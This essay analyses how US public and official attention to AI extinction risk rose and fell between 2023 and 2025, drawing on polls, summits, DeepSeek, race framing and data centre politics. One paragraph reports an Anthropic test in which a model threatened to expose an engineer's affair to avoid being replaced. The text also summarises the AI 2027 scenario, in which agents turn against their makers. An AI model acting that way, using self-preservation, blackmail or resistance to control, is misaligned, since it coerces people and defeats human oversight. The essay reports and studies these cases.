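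It is impossible to say how much ChatGPT and the warnings from AI builders each contributed, but two comparisons suggest that both were needed. Lemoine's story about an astonishing chatbot did not start a wave, and in that case the public could not use the chatbot and no experts supported him. During ChatGPT's first ten weeks, the public had access but there were few prominent warnings from builders, and people talked a great deal about AI but little about extinction. This is a reasonable guess rather than a finding, since there is only one case of each.

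Many more people had heard the warnings than had AI in mind when they thought about the end of humanity. Among Americans, the share who did so unprompted rose only from 7 to 12 per cent by April 2023, and had risen little further a year later, after Hinton's departure and the extinction statement.

### Bletchley Park and the OpenAI board

Governments responded faster than they had to any earlier warning about AI. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May and announced an international summit on 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement. In July two popular films, *Oppenheimer* and a *Mission: Impossible* with a rogue AI as its villain, gave journalists more chances to discuss the subject. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test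 results with the government. The order also covered fraud, privacy, discrimination and jobs.

At a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute. The summit turned a warning from scientists and companies into an official position, and created bodies that could keep working after the public lost interest. It came late in the wave, which fits the pattern Peters and Hogwood found for earlier issues.

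Two weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Because the board belonged to the non-profit that was meant to put humanity's interests before profit, many reporters described a battle between caution and speed. There was little evidence for that account. The board never cited a safety concern, and Emmett Shear, who ran the company for part of that week, said a disagreement over safety had not been the reason. Still, the crisis gave the public a concrete reason to doubt that AI companies could restrain themselves. The directors had the legal power to remove their chief executive, but the staff and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had enough influence to bring him back.

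## Why did the 2023 surge fade during 2024?

Talk of extinction began to decline in the second half of 2023, although AI stayed in the news and more people were using it. Google searches for existential risk from AI had risen sharply that spring and were falling by the end of the year. Searches for "AI" rose, and in June 2024 the term scored 100 on a five-year Google Trends chart, according to CoinDesk's *AI-Related Coins Slide as Google Search Shows Peak Retail Investor Interest* (2024). It made up a larger share of searches then than when the extinction statement came out.

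Television coverage is harder to interpret because the two GDELT Project counts cited here don't separate stories about danger from stories about products. *Generative AI Coverage Steady In Business Press But Fall In Search Interest* describes a jump in mentions of "generative AI" and "large language models" on business channels in April 2023, then a fairly steady level from July. General news channels hardly used the terms. By mid-April 2024 OpenAI had "largely faded" from television news, according to *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (2024), though some of that fall was inevitable after the drama of Altman's dismissal.

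### What people still knew and feared

Americans became less worried about human extinction from AI, but no less worried about AI in general. YouGov (2023) asked about AI ending the human race and repeated the question a year later. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports the share who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) counts companies whose annual reports mention risks from AI.

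| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% (November–December) | YouGov |
| Americans more concerned than excited about AI | 52% | 51% | Pew Research Center |
| Americans who name AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction | 12% (April) | 15% (April) | Existential Risk Observatory |
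| Americans who ever use AI tools | – | 51% (March), 59% (November–December) | YouGov |
| Company annual reports that mention AI risk | 9.8% | 30.4% | *The AI Risk Observatory* |

Worry about extinction fell by seven points after November 2023, more than the margin of error on the change, which is about five points. The November poll took place three days after OpenAI's board fired Altman, yet worry was no higher than in April. The rise in company reports is partly a delayed effect of ChatGPT, because most reports published in 2023 covered financial years that ended in 2022. Company reports also describe risks to the business, which are seldom risks to humanity.

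People were paying less attention to extinction, but unprompted awareness did not fall, so they had not forgotten the idea. Support for a government-mandated pause rose from 56 to 66 per cent over the Observatory's surveys, according to PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause. The fear of extinction, however, weakened along with the attention. By contrast, people tweeted less about climate change during COVID-19 but stayed just as concerned. The fear of extinction from AI was newer and rested on what experts had said in a few months of 2023, so it may have needed repeated warnings to last.

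### Chatbots became ordinary

In May 2024, Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* argued that fears of a runaway machine looked "increasingly far-fetched" because the public had become used to the tools' limits and frustrations. Many commentators shared this explanation. That same month, Google's new AI search summaries advised people to put glue on pizza. Experience outweighed description in Weber's card experiments, so familiarity with the tools' flaws would be expected to reduce these fears.

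The polls only partly support the idea that familiarity calmed people. Use of AI tools rose during 2024 while worry about extinction fell. But among Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI, 49 per cent feared that it would end humanity, compared with 36 per cent of all Americans. A later YouGov poll also found that worry was back at 43 per cent by June 2025, when chatbots were even more familiar. Familiarity may have made the old warnings less vivid without stopping people from worrying about new ones.

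Some people also thought that a deadline had passed. In Techdirt's *2024*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a severe critic of those who warn of extinction, described a panic that "reached a peak and then fell down". A reader commented that they remembered predictions that humans would go extinct that year. The well-known warnings of 2023 had not included this prediction. Hinton, for example, had guessed that machines would surpass people in 5 to 20 years. A warning with no date is hard to refute, but listeners can assume a date and feel misled when it passes. The deepfakes that many had feared would disrupt the 2024 elections also did less visible damage than forecast.

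### Disappointment with the technology

Warnings about superintelligence assume that AI will become enormously capable, so they are less convincing when the technology looks weak. In the summer of 2024, analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs and the investment firm Sequoia asked whether investment in AI would ever earn a return. OpenAI had not released a model called GPT-5. In November, reporters wrote that the leading laboratories were getting smaller improvements from making their models bigger.

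Vicsek and colleagues studied an earlier period of disappointment. Coders read 208 articles centred on AI from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, published between July 2021 and June 2022. They looked for hype, meaning extremely positive or grandiose expectations, and for disappointment, meaning claims that AI had fallen short of earlier promises. Most articles contained neither, but disappointment was more common than hype. Fifty-three per cent of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The word "superintelligence" almost never appeared, and when it did, it was usually as an example of overblown claims.

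An article's tone depended heavily on who was quoted. When journalists quoted only people with a stake in the product under discussion, 71 per cent of the articles were mainly positive, compared with 12 per cent when they quoted nobody with a stake.

Those articles predate ChatGPT, so they aren't direct evidence about 2024. They do show that coverage has combined disappointment with silence about extinction before. Both may simply result from journalists' interest in existing products, the focus of nine in ten articles. Vicsek and colleagues suggest that research after ChatGPT should also look for "doomsday hype", which combines very high expectations of AI's growth with a belief that it will be catastrophic. By that definition, doubts about AI's growth should reduce both hopes and fears.

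*Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a thesis on the same three newspapers, found that existential risk was still a recurrent fear in their coverage, alongside disinformation, lost jobs, bias and environmental harm. It sorted 300 randomly chosen articles from 2024 into eight frames, one of which was "AI Boom vs. Bubble". Because the thesis covers only one year, it cannot show how much the balance of coverage had shifted. Existential risk was also a minor theme in the wider press. In the sample of news about AI's harms in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), it accounted for 6.7 per cent of North American coverage and 9.0 per cent of European coverage, while half of the North American coverage dealt with risks to society.

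Doubts about AI investment came too late to have started the decline. They were strongest from June 2024, when searches for existential risk had been falling for months and *Axios* had already declared the argument over. The doubts probably made a revival less likely that year.

### Summits, elections and wars

By the spring of 2024, Biden's executive order on AI was in force and Britain and the United States had safety institutes. In May, a second summit, in Seoul, obtained safety promises from 16 companies. This official action does not seem to have reassured the public, since at the end of the year 68 per cent of Americans told YouGov that they wanted more regulation of AI, half of them "much more". The summits may have reduced press coverage, however, because an agreement on how to test models is less newsworthy than a warning that everyone will die, and staff at a government institute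 rarely make headlines.

Competition from other news is also a plausible cause. The war in Ukraine continued, another began in Gaza in October 2023, and the American presidential election topped global news searches in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The GDELT Project's *"Climate Change" Mentions On US 24/7 TV News Have Halved* (2024) reports that even climate change, an established subject, was mentioned half as often on American news channels during the 2024 campaign as during the 2020 campaign. Both were election years, so an election alone cannot explain the difference.

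The timing also counts against the election as the main cause. OpenAI had faded from television seven months before the vote. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, which analyzed 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, found that coverage of AI rose in October 2024, at the height of the campaign. Editors evidently still had room for AI. They may have had less room for its more distant dangers, but the headline count does not separate coverage of those dangers from other AI coverage.

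### The accelerationists and a discredited movement

People who wanted rapid AI progress became better organised. Accelerationists argue that AI's benefits are so great that slowing its development would be a grave wrong. Their best-known advocate, the investor Marc Andreessen, published long essays in June and October 2023 that attacked fears of human extinction. According to a summary of TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024* (2025), fast development with little regulation won more support during 2024, partly as a way to help the United States compete with China. In July, the Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI.

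AI safety advocates had a damaged reputation. Many donors to AI safety work belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. One of its most famous supporters, Sam Bankman-Fried, ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Two of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman also had ties to the movement, and critics described his dismissal as an attempt by believers to wreck a successful company. Weiss-Blatt put the movement's spending on existential risk from AI at $1.6 billion, though her total includes $665 million that the Future of Life Institute raised from a single donation of cryptocurrency.

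FTX collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT appeared, before the surge began, so its failure did not stop the warnings of 2023 from spreading. Most Americans had probably never heard of effective altruism, so its disgrace is more likely to have affected officials, investors and journalists, who now had a reason to treat warnings as the product of a rich and eccentric faction. The accelerationists did not win over the public either. In the summer of 2024, Americans still tended to oppose speeding up AI and to agree that it might seriously endanger humanity.

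### The resignations at OpenAI

On 14 May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike announced that they were leaving. They had led a team that OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling superintelligence, and the company had promised the team a fifth of its computing power. Three days later Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team. Journalists then revealed that the company had threatened to take away departing employees' shares unless they promised never to criticise it, and Altman apologised. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter demanding the right to warn the public.

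On Kasperson and colleagues' account, the departures from OpenAI should have been a stronger signal event than Hinton's departure from Google. Leike, unlike Hinton, accused his employer of neglecting safety, and the secrecy agreements suggested that the company had something to hide. The story made news for a few weeks but didn't start a new wave of attention. Within a week it was competing with an easily understood complaint from the actress Scarlett Johansson that OpenAI's new voice assistant sounded like her. Few people outside the industry knew who Sutskever and Leike were. A resignation in protest also alarms people more when they already suspect that the danger is close, and no startling new model accompanied their warning. *Axios* took Sutskever's exit as proof that his side had lost.

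### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 the Californian state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI models. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them if a model contributed to mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it, as did many academics and founders of small companies, who feared it would discourage developers from publishing their models for anyone to use. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was.

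People in the AI industry argued about SB 1047 for months, but there is little sign that voters followed the debate. Polls commissioned by the bill's supporters found large majorities in favour, while a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce described the bill differently and found more people against it than for it. Answers depend this much on wording when most respondents are hearing about a proposal for the first time. Newsom could therefore veto the bill without losing much public support. That same month he signed laws against deceptive deepfakes, whose victims included politicians and actors voters could name.

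### How far Downs's account fits

In Downs's third stage, people realise what a remedy would require them to give up. Something like this happened in 2024 among legislators and companies. The debate over SB 1047 was largely about how much it would hinder innovation, and Gabriele Mazzini, the lead author of the European Union's AI Act, conceded that "the regulatory bar maybe has been set too high". Ordinary voters hardly went through this stage. Nobody had asked them to give up chatbots, and two-thirds of them still wanted more regulation. The timing doesn't fit Downs's account either, because searches had begun to fall before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

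The fourth stage, in which people become discouraged, avoid the subject or grow bored, fits better, and boredom is the most likely of the three. Columbia Journalism Review had described a similar cycle in coverage of new technology, which moves from catastrophe and utopia to practical effects and then declines. This can happen simply because journalists run out of new things to report, and after the extinction statement it was hard to issue a more dramatic warning. Downs also seems right that attention settles above its starting point, if unprompted awareness is a guide. In April 2024, unprompted awareness was still about double its level just after ChatGPT's release.

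AI kept improving while public attention declined, whereas Downs assumed that the underlying problem stays roughly the same as interest in it fades. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and in December it announced o3, which did far better on difficult mathematics and programming. Both impressed specialists much more than they did the general public.

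## What did the DeepSeek release of January 2025 change?

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which had come out four months earlier. OpenAI kept o1's inner workings secret, but anyone could download R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and use or modify them for free. DeepSeek did not publish the training data.

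The release of R1 put AI back on front pages after a year in which talk of extinction had declined, but the stories were mostly about money and national rivalry.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

The most repeated claim about DeepSeek was that it had built its model for about $5.6 million, supposedly a fiftieth of what comparable models cost. The figure is for V3, a general-purpose model that DeepSeek released in December 2024 and then developed into R1. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives $5.576 million.

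DeepSeek stated that this figure covered only the official training of V3, not earlier research or the trial runs in which engineers compared designs and data. A rental price also leaves out what a company pays to buy its chips and employ its staff. Turning V3 into R1 added little to the cost. The training times in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) total about 147,000 chip-hours, or roughly $300,000 at the same rental price, again without the research.

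Some Americans suspected fraud. The entrepreneur Neal Khosla wrote that the Chinese state was behind a false cost figure meant to make American AI unprofitable. The reported amount of computing is plausible, however. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses V3's size and the amount of text it learned from to estimate that training should have taken about 2.5 million chip-hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta's Llama 3.1, a model of similar quality, took 30.84 million hours on better chips. DeepSeek had therefore trained V3 very cheaply. But the $5.6 million was not comparable with the billions that American companies were investing, because it covered one training run, while the billions paid for years of research, wages and data centres.

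### From the app charts to the stock market

Investors took a week to react. On Sunday 26 January Marc Andreessen, the investor who had attacked fears of extinction in 2023, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner (2025), *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957 had shocked Americans who assumed they were ahead in technology. By Monday DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT to become the most popular free app in Apple's American store, and it topped charts in Europe too (Radio Free Asia (2025), *China’s DeepSeek AI tops app charts in US, Europe*).

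Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, lost 17 per cent of its value that day. The $589 billion loss was the largest in American stock market history, more than double the previous record of about $279 billion, according to a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore. Investors feared that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if good models could be built with less hardware.

That evening President Trump told House Republicans in Florida that the release should be "a wake-up call for our industries", which he said had to concentrate on winning. He also called the cheaper method "a positive" because American companies could use it and save money. DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025) quotes both remarks.

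R1 fits Kasperson and colleagues' idea of a signal event, since people took a free chatbot as a sign of something much larger. They were alarmed that America's lead in AI was smaller than they had thought. R1 had done what its makers wanted, so it gave nobody a new reason to fear losing control of AI.

The attention was also brief, at least on the social network Bluesky. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, followed 17 communities, including AI researchers, economists and artists opposed to AI, from January 2025 to August 2026, and counted the weekly posts that named any of five model families. DeepSeek's launch produced the highest peak, above GPT-5's, and then mentions fell to a low, flat level. These users are not a representative sample of the public, and the count does not distinguish a post about installing R1 from one about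 a race with China.

### Why a rival makes caution look pointless

If a Chinese laboratory will build a dangerous technology whatever America does, an American law that slows American laboratories does not prevent the danger and only changes who controls the technology. If the first country to build superintelligence also gains lasting dominance, America loses a great deal by being cautious and is no safer. A person can believe every warning about AI and still reach this conclusion. The race argument is therefore harder to answer than the claim that AI is harmless, because more evidence of AI's power makes the race seem more urgent.

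Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three assumptions: a lead will last, safety rules slow companies down a lot, and moving faster makes a country more secure. The DeepSeek release is most relevant to the first. It made China hard to dismiss as a rival, but it also showed how short a lead can be, since R1 caught up with o1 in about four months. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. An advantage of a few months is too small to justify giving up safety rules. Abiri's case against the second assumption is weaker, because much of the research on whether rules encourage invention concerns environmental law, and AI may differ.

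*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues against racing, while taking seriously the possibility that a few months' lead would be decisive if AI started to improve itself rapidly. Supporters of racing can cite the same possibility in their favour. The paper describes three risks, the first of which is that the United States might lose the race. Fear of falling behind might also start a war, because governments can count planes and missiles but not the abilities of AI systems, so each side might misjudge the other's strength and act too quickly in a crisis. And companies in a hurry might skimp on safety and lose control of what they build, which would harm the winning country as much as the losing one.

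The disagreement is mainly about how likely loss of control is. People who think it very unlikely see a Chinese victory as the greater danger, so racing may be sensible in their view, while people who think it likely see no benefit in winning the race.

People who argue for racing also assume that nobody can persuade the rival to stop. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear weapons in 1972, during the Cold War. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the two countries held further talks on AI in 2026. But the Soviet Union also signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972 and went on making them in secret. Violations of an AI agreement would also be hard to detect, because satellites can photograph missile silos but cannot show what a data centre is training.

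Some critics doubt that China is racing at all. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), describes the race for dominance between the United States and China as largely a fiction, and thinks the real race is among companies based mainly in America. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on research with him, points out that China's main AI plan is about using AI throughout the economy and never mentions artificial general intelligence. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, have said that they want to build general intelligence, and a company can race without its government's help. The evidence that the US government misread the Chinese government's plans is stronger than the evidence that American laboratories had no Chinese rivals.

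### Paris, Munich and a change of name

Three weeks after R1 came out, France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the other leaders, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and said he had come to talk about opportunity. He warned that authoritarian governments were stealing AI and using it for surveillance and propaganda, and that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a rejection of European caution.

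Sixty countries, including China, signed a declaration supporting open, inclusive and ethical AI. The United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A minister gave the same reasons in a letter five months later (Twycross (2025)). If those were its reasons, Britain wanted the declaration to pay more attention to danger, whereas Vance thought governments were already too worried. Downing Street denied following Trump, though an expert at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, found it hard to see what the government disagreed with in the text.

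On 14 February the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's work on chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The AI Now Institute (2025), a critic of the AI industry, interpreted the change as a turn towards defence. Kyle's examples all involve misuse of AI, and a government can easily promise to protect people from its enemies while racing to build AI faster than they do.

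### How much was new?

DeepSeek caused few of these decisions. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day R1 came out, but his party had promised this the previous July. He signed a replacement on 23 January, before the markets fell. His AI adviser David Sacks then cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right. France had chosen the name "AI Action Summit" in 2024, so the change from "Safety" to "Action" was not a response to DeepSeek. The British government had published its plan for economic growth through AI a week before the release.

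The framing of AI as a race was much older than the DeepSeek release. In 2017 China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and American companies and military contractors soon began to cite it. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) described an AI race that had "long since established itself". Competition was the most common of the four frames that Imbrie and colleagues counted in American news in 2020.

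The frame had also changed what officials meant by danger. In 2021 and 2022, American policymakers went from worrying about anyone misusing AI to worrying about China in particular, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. In October 2022, Biden restricted sales of advanced chips to China. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) finds "AI nationalism" in the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024, the series in which Sam Altman testified. Two months before R1, a commission set up by Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first.

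DeepSeek added an example that anyone could install on a phone, but it did not settle how to win the race. Two sides each said that their policy would do so. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted tighter limits on chip exports to keep China behind, and DeepSeek's chief executive had said that his problem was the chip bans, not money. Nvidia and Sacks wanted to sell more American technology abroad so that the world would depend on it.

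### Did the race push danger out of the news?

The claim that DeepSeek replaced talk of safety with talk of competition is only an impression, because nobody appears to have published a count of race language and risk language before and after January 2025. Huynh and colleagues counted the names of models, Imbrie and colleagues covered only the years up to 2020, and *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* did not separate articles about danger from the rest. A proper test would compare, month by month, the share of AI articles that mention a race or China with the share that mention extinction or loss of control. If race coverage crowded out coverage of danger, the second share should have fallen faster after R1 than it did in 2024.

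Research on elections gives some reason to take that impression seriously. Journalists often cover a campaign as a horse race, reporting who is ahead more than what the candidates would do. Scholars have found that this can make voters less informed and more distrustful, and that it often exaggerates the leader's strengths and the trailing candidate's weaknesses. In the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Jockeying for attention*, published three months before R1, Andy Lee Roth and Shealeigh Voitl argue that coverage of AI has the same faults. They recommend "Not the odds, but the stakes," a rule that the press critic Jay Rosen devised for covering elections.

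Hetzner's article on R1 was mostly about which country seemed to be winning, with very little about what either would do with more powerful AI. Hetzner suggested that China might be about to overtake the United States, although R1 had only matched o1 and OpenAI had already announced o3. The comparison with elections is an analogy, and Roth and Voitl did not test how race stories affect readers of AI news. If such stories did persuade people that speed mattered most, the effect did not last, since 73 per cent of respondents in a September 2026 poll put safe development ahead of keeping a lead.

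## What brought public concern back in 2025?

While DeepSeek prompted governments to talk about a race, two kinds of complaint about AI became more common among the American public. One was the old argument that superintelligence could kill everyone, which returned in a scenario, a bestselling book and a statement signed by a British prince. The other came from people worried about their children, jobs, electricity bills or data centres planned near their towns, concerns that didn't depend on any opinion about superintelligence. In the summer, people from both groups opposed the same clause in a tax bill.

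### A scenario, a book and a statement

On 3 April 2025 five forecasters published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the near future. Its lead writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain hands its research over to AI agents, and each generation of agents builds a more capable one. In 2027 the staff discover that the newest agent is working against them. In one ending the company races on because China is close behind, and the AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and regains control.

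The story moves fast because the forecasters assumed that AIs would greatly speed up research. They thought that reaching full superintelligence might take a hundred years of research at a human pace, and that AIs would do most of it in about a year. The writer Steve Newman objected that every part of the work would have to speed up by a similar amount, since a single slow step, such as waiting for an experiment to run, would hold up the rest. Defenders replied that better researchers would need fewer experiments.

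Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within a few weeks, and 166,000 watched one long interview about the scenario, according to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027 Media, Reactions, Criticism*. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* quotes Vice-President JD Vance telling the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Gyges complains that many people took the scenario as a warning about competition with China, when it was about unsafe AI. If Gyges is right, January's framing of AI as a race had shaped how people read a story about losing control.

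The 2023 warnings had mostly lacked dates, whereas *AI 2027* had a year in its title. The date made the forecast vivid but also meant it could become outdated, and by May Kokotajlo was already saying that 2028 was his best guess. *AI 2027* also predicted that in 2027, even with AI systems able to hack on their own, only 4 per cent of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem.

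Laboratories and outside researchers also published tests in which models behaved deceptively. In the best-known test, from May 2025, Anthropic gave a model access to a fictional company's emails, from which it learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic had designed the situation to leave it few other options, so the test was evidence of what a model might do under pressure, but little evidence of how often that would happen in ordinary use. Most Americans seem to have missed such findings. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under half correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer correctly judged its ability to act to avoid being shut down.

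Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody can ensure what a system will want, and that a superintelligence built this way would kill everyone on Earth. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which turned to public warnings around 2022 after two decades of mostly technical research. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* combined nonfiction list and number eight among hardcovers, according to the forum thread *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. These rankings are relative to other books that week and don't show how many copies were sold. One person in the thread was puzzled that such a successful book had so few Amazon reviews.

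The interviews probably reached many more people than the book did. MIRI (2025) estimates their audience in the millions and acknowledges that the book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. The actress Whoopi Goldberg, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon endorsed the book. Despite this attention, MIRI's fundraiser that winter, its first in six years, fell well short of its $6 million target, even with a matching grant.

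On 22 October the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. By the end of the year more than 100,000 people had signed, over three times as many as signed the 2023 pause letter. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, though all three had signed the extinction statement.

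### The data centre at the edge of town

During the same months, parents sued chatbot companies over the deaths of their children, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. Complaints about data centres, where AI companies train and run their models, turned into local politics most easily. Data centres cover large areas of land, use enormous amounts of electricity and often need water for cooling. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre. In November, Georgia voters replaced two Republicans with Democrats on the commission that regulates electricity prices, after a campaign about rising bills in which data centres were a major issue.

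Unlike a forecast of extinction, a data centre is something that television can film, neighbours can trace to a named company, and a council has to vote on by a certain date. It also burdens a few people while the benefits go elsewhere, as in Downs's account, except that companies keep proposing new data centres near more people.

Good national polling on the subject began only late in the year. AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) found that in October 2025, 72 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's effect on the environment. It found less concern about air travel, meat and cryptocurrencies. The following March, in Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71 per cent opposed building an AI data centre locally, including 48 per cent who strongly opposed it. Only 53 per cent opposed a local nuclear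 power plant, and that figure had never passed 63 per cent since Gallup began asking in 2001.

Half of the opponents told Gallup that data centres used too many resources, citing water and energy equally often. About a fifth mentioned traffic, crowding or the loss of land, and a similar share mentioned economic costs, including higher utility bills. Far fewer mentioned concerns about AI itself. Semafor's *Data centers are wildly unpopular, poll shows* connects the hostility of politicians in both parties to rising energy prices, but Gallup's figures suggest that bills were not the main cause of public opposition. People who worried about the cost and supply of energy were only eight percentage points more likely to oppose a data centre than people who did not, while people who worried about the environment were 26 points more likely to oppose one than people who did not.

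The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) puts opposition to local data centres at 49 per cent in its survey ending in March 2026, far below Gallup's figure for the same month, perhaps because the two surveys offered different answer choices. By July, opposition had risen to 61 per cent. The share of people who thought the government did too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 per cent over the same period, so people can evidently turn against data centres without changing their minds about AI.

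### Ninety-nine votes to one

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Under the Senate's version, published in June, states that enforced such laws risked losing their share of $500 million in new broadband funds, as Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* explains. Nearly 100 state laws were at stake, and legislators had proposed nearly 1,000 more.

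Microsoft, Meta and the White House's technology advisers wanted the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Supporters argued that companies could not follow 50 sets of rules and still stay ahead of China. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents.

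The ban's ten-year length united the two camps. Parents who wanted a law on chatbots faced a ten-year wait, and anyone who took *AI 2027* seriously expected superintelligence well before the ban ended. Amodei wrote in the *New York Times* that AI might change the world fundamentally within two years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the House bill without noticing the clause, said that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years and that tying the states' hands was dangerous.

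In the Senate, though, the argument was mostly about familiar harms. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that Republican dissenters spoke of deepfakes, lost jobs and states' rights. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had a law against AI-generated imitations of people, agreed with the clause's sponsor, Ted Cruz, to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, replied that their version "does nothing to protect kids or consumers", according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the clause.

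The Senate voted to remove the ban early on 1 July, by 99 votes to one. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because the ban's supporters had little to gain by defending it once the deal had collapsed, and even Cruz voted to remove it. After the vote, the Democrat Ed Markey said that Congress would not "sell out our kids and local communities" to enrich technology billionaires, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). Some people opposed the ban because of superintelligence, but politicians evidently thought that protecting children and neighbourhoods was a better reason to give voters.

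In the autumn after the vote, Republican leaders tried and failed to attach a similar ban to a defence bill. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Why 53 per cent thought AI would destroy humanity

In late October, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults and found that 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that "AI will destroy humanity". Twenty per cent thought it very likely and 34 per cent somewhat likely, which don't add up to 53 because of rounding.

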